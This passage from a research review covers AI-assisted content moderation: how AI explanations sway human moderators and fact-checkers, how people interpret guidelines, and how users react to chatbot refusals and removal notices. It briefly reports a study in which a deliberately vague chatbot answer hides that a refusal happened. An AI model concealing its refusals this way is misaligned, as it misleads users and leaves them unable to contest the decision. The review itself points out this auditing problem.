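Studies of other people are more concerning. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 argue both that each of 100 tweets was hateful and that it wasn't. They then had 2,400 crowd workers rate the tweets with or without these arguments. The arguments led workers to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets.

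One tweet suggested banning Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated its hatefulness at 2, 2 and 4 out of 5. Three others who saw an argument that it was hateful rated it 4, 1 and 4, and another three who saw an argument that it wasn't rated it 2, 1 and 1. Because the raters were different each time, some of the variation isn't due to the explanations. The original annotators had disagreed about half of the tweets in the study, which makes those tweets easier to argue about than most.

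Readers may notice that an explanation is poor even when no one asks them to reconsider the verdict. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated explanations that language models had written for hate-speech verdicts. They gave lower marks for content to explanations of wrong verdicts, which could still be fluent but tended to include irrelevant or excessive detail. However, the annotators' task was to rate quality, and a moderator with a queue of posts might read less carefully.

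Crowd workers in the GPT-3 study made fewer mistakes when they saw the arguments for both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on people in Germany who had to report illegal posts and choose the provision of criminal law that each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision and a reason for it. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Everyone received correct help with one illegal post and misleading help with another.

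In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reviewers judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. They focused on 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was unsure. Some reviewers saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages, while others also saw its reasoning and verdict.

| Task and help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
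|---|---|---|
| Reporting: one suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Reporting: arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Fact-checking: no help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Fact-checking: evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Fact-checking: evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

In both studies, the help that led to the highest accuracy when the AI was right also did the most damage when it was wrong. The better choice for a platform therefore depends on how often its AI is right. If it is right a fraction p of the time, the two kinds of help for reporting give equal accuracy when

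0.867p + 0.46(1 − p) = 0.82p + 0.74(1 − p)

which happens at p ≈ 0.86. Below that, the arguments for and against give better results. This is a rough estimate, because the difference between 86.7% and 82.0% wasn't statistically significant. The arguments also cost time, raising the median for a correctly assisted report from 204 to 236 seconds.

People were worst at catching wrong suggestions that were nearly right, such as incitement to crime for a post that was incitement to hatred. They more easily rejected provisions unrelated to the post. This is a problem for checks that name a category, since a detailed taxonomy has many similar categories that people can confuse.

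Participants in the reporting study also had to explain why the post was illegal, and two trained coders graded these explanations. Although participants' choices improved, Sekwenz and colleagues found no reliable difference in explanation quality between the two kinds of help, or between either kind and no help.

In the fact-checking study, showing reviewers evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A moderation tool could similarly show what a coded phrase means and hide its verdict until the moderator has decided. That is a guess from a different task, though, and practice may remove the benefit. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of reviewers, who had become much more accurate on their own, the evidence no longer helped. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict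 and confidence, made them do worse than they did with no help. Professional moderators have had far more practice than these reviewers.

### What a cited rule does for users

Snapchat's moderators already knew the clause that the experiment showed them, but a user whose post is removed may never have read it and may not be able to apply it. Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?*, asked people to judge posts under the guidelines of ten platforms. The participants interpreted the guidelines inconsistently, especially the longer ones. In a second experiment, shortening Meta's guidelines without changing the rules did not reduce disagreement. The researchers recommend clearer guidance with more examples.

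Most experiments on users measure how they feel about an explanation. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,936 participants, found that people who flag posts considered the process more transparent when they could see the community guidelines. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations made people more satisfied with a chatbot's refusals if it refused rarely but not if it refused often. Those refusals cited missing or conflicting information, not a content policy. The 599 participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Satisfaction is evidently a poor measure of whether an explanation helps someone judge a system.

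Users' reactions can favour a less auditable design. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared ways for a chatbot to respond to a potentially harmful request. Their 480 participants reacted less negatively to a refusal with a reason than to a bare one. Apart from a full answer, the response they disliked least was a deliberately vague one that gave general information without mentioning a refusal. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a bare refusal. But a user who receives such an answer may not know that a check intervened, and so may be unable to contest it.

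In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) used 11.8 million Reddit removal messages from 2021 to 2025 to study what users did after a removal. Users counted as compliant if their posting didn't drop sharply and their posts didn't keep getting removed. Messages from bots were followed by more compliance than messages from human moderators. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could increase it after serious ones. Every user in the data received a message, so the study can't show whether sending a message works better than sending none. Moderators chose what to write, and may have written longer explanations to users already likely to cause trouble. Users can also comply without understanding the rule, or after a mistaken removal.

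Platforms' own figures don't fill this gap. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports that notification rates rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These rates measure whether notices were delivered. The German civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) alleges, in a complaint under the EU's rules on giving reasons, that Facebook's notices don't address the circumstances of each case.

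No published experiment seems to have tested whether citing the rule helps users recognise a wrong decision or win an appeal. A platform could test this by randomly giving users a category name, the full clause, or the clause with the relevant words of their post tagged. Independent reviewers would need to judge a sample of the removals, including those that nobody appealed, because otherwise an explanation that discouraged justified appeals would look like a success.
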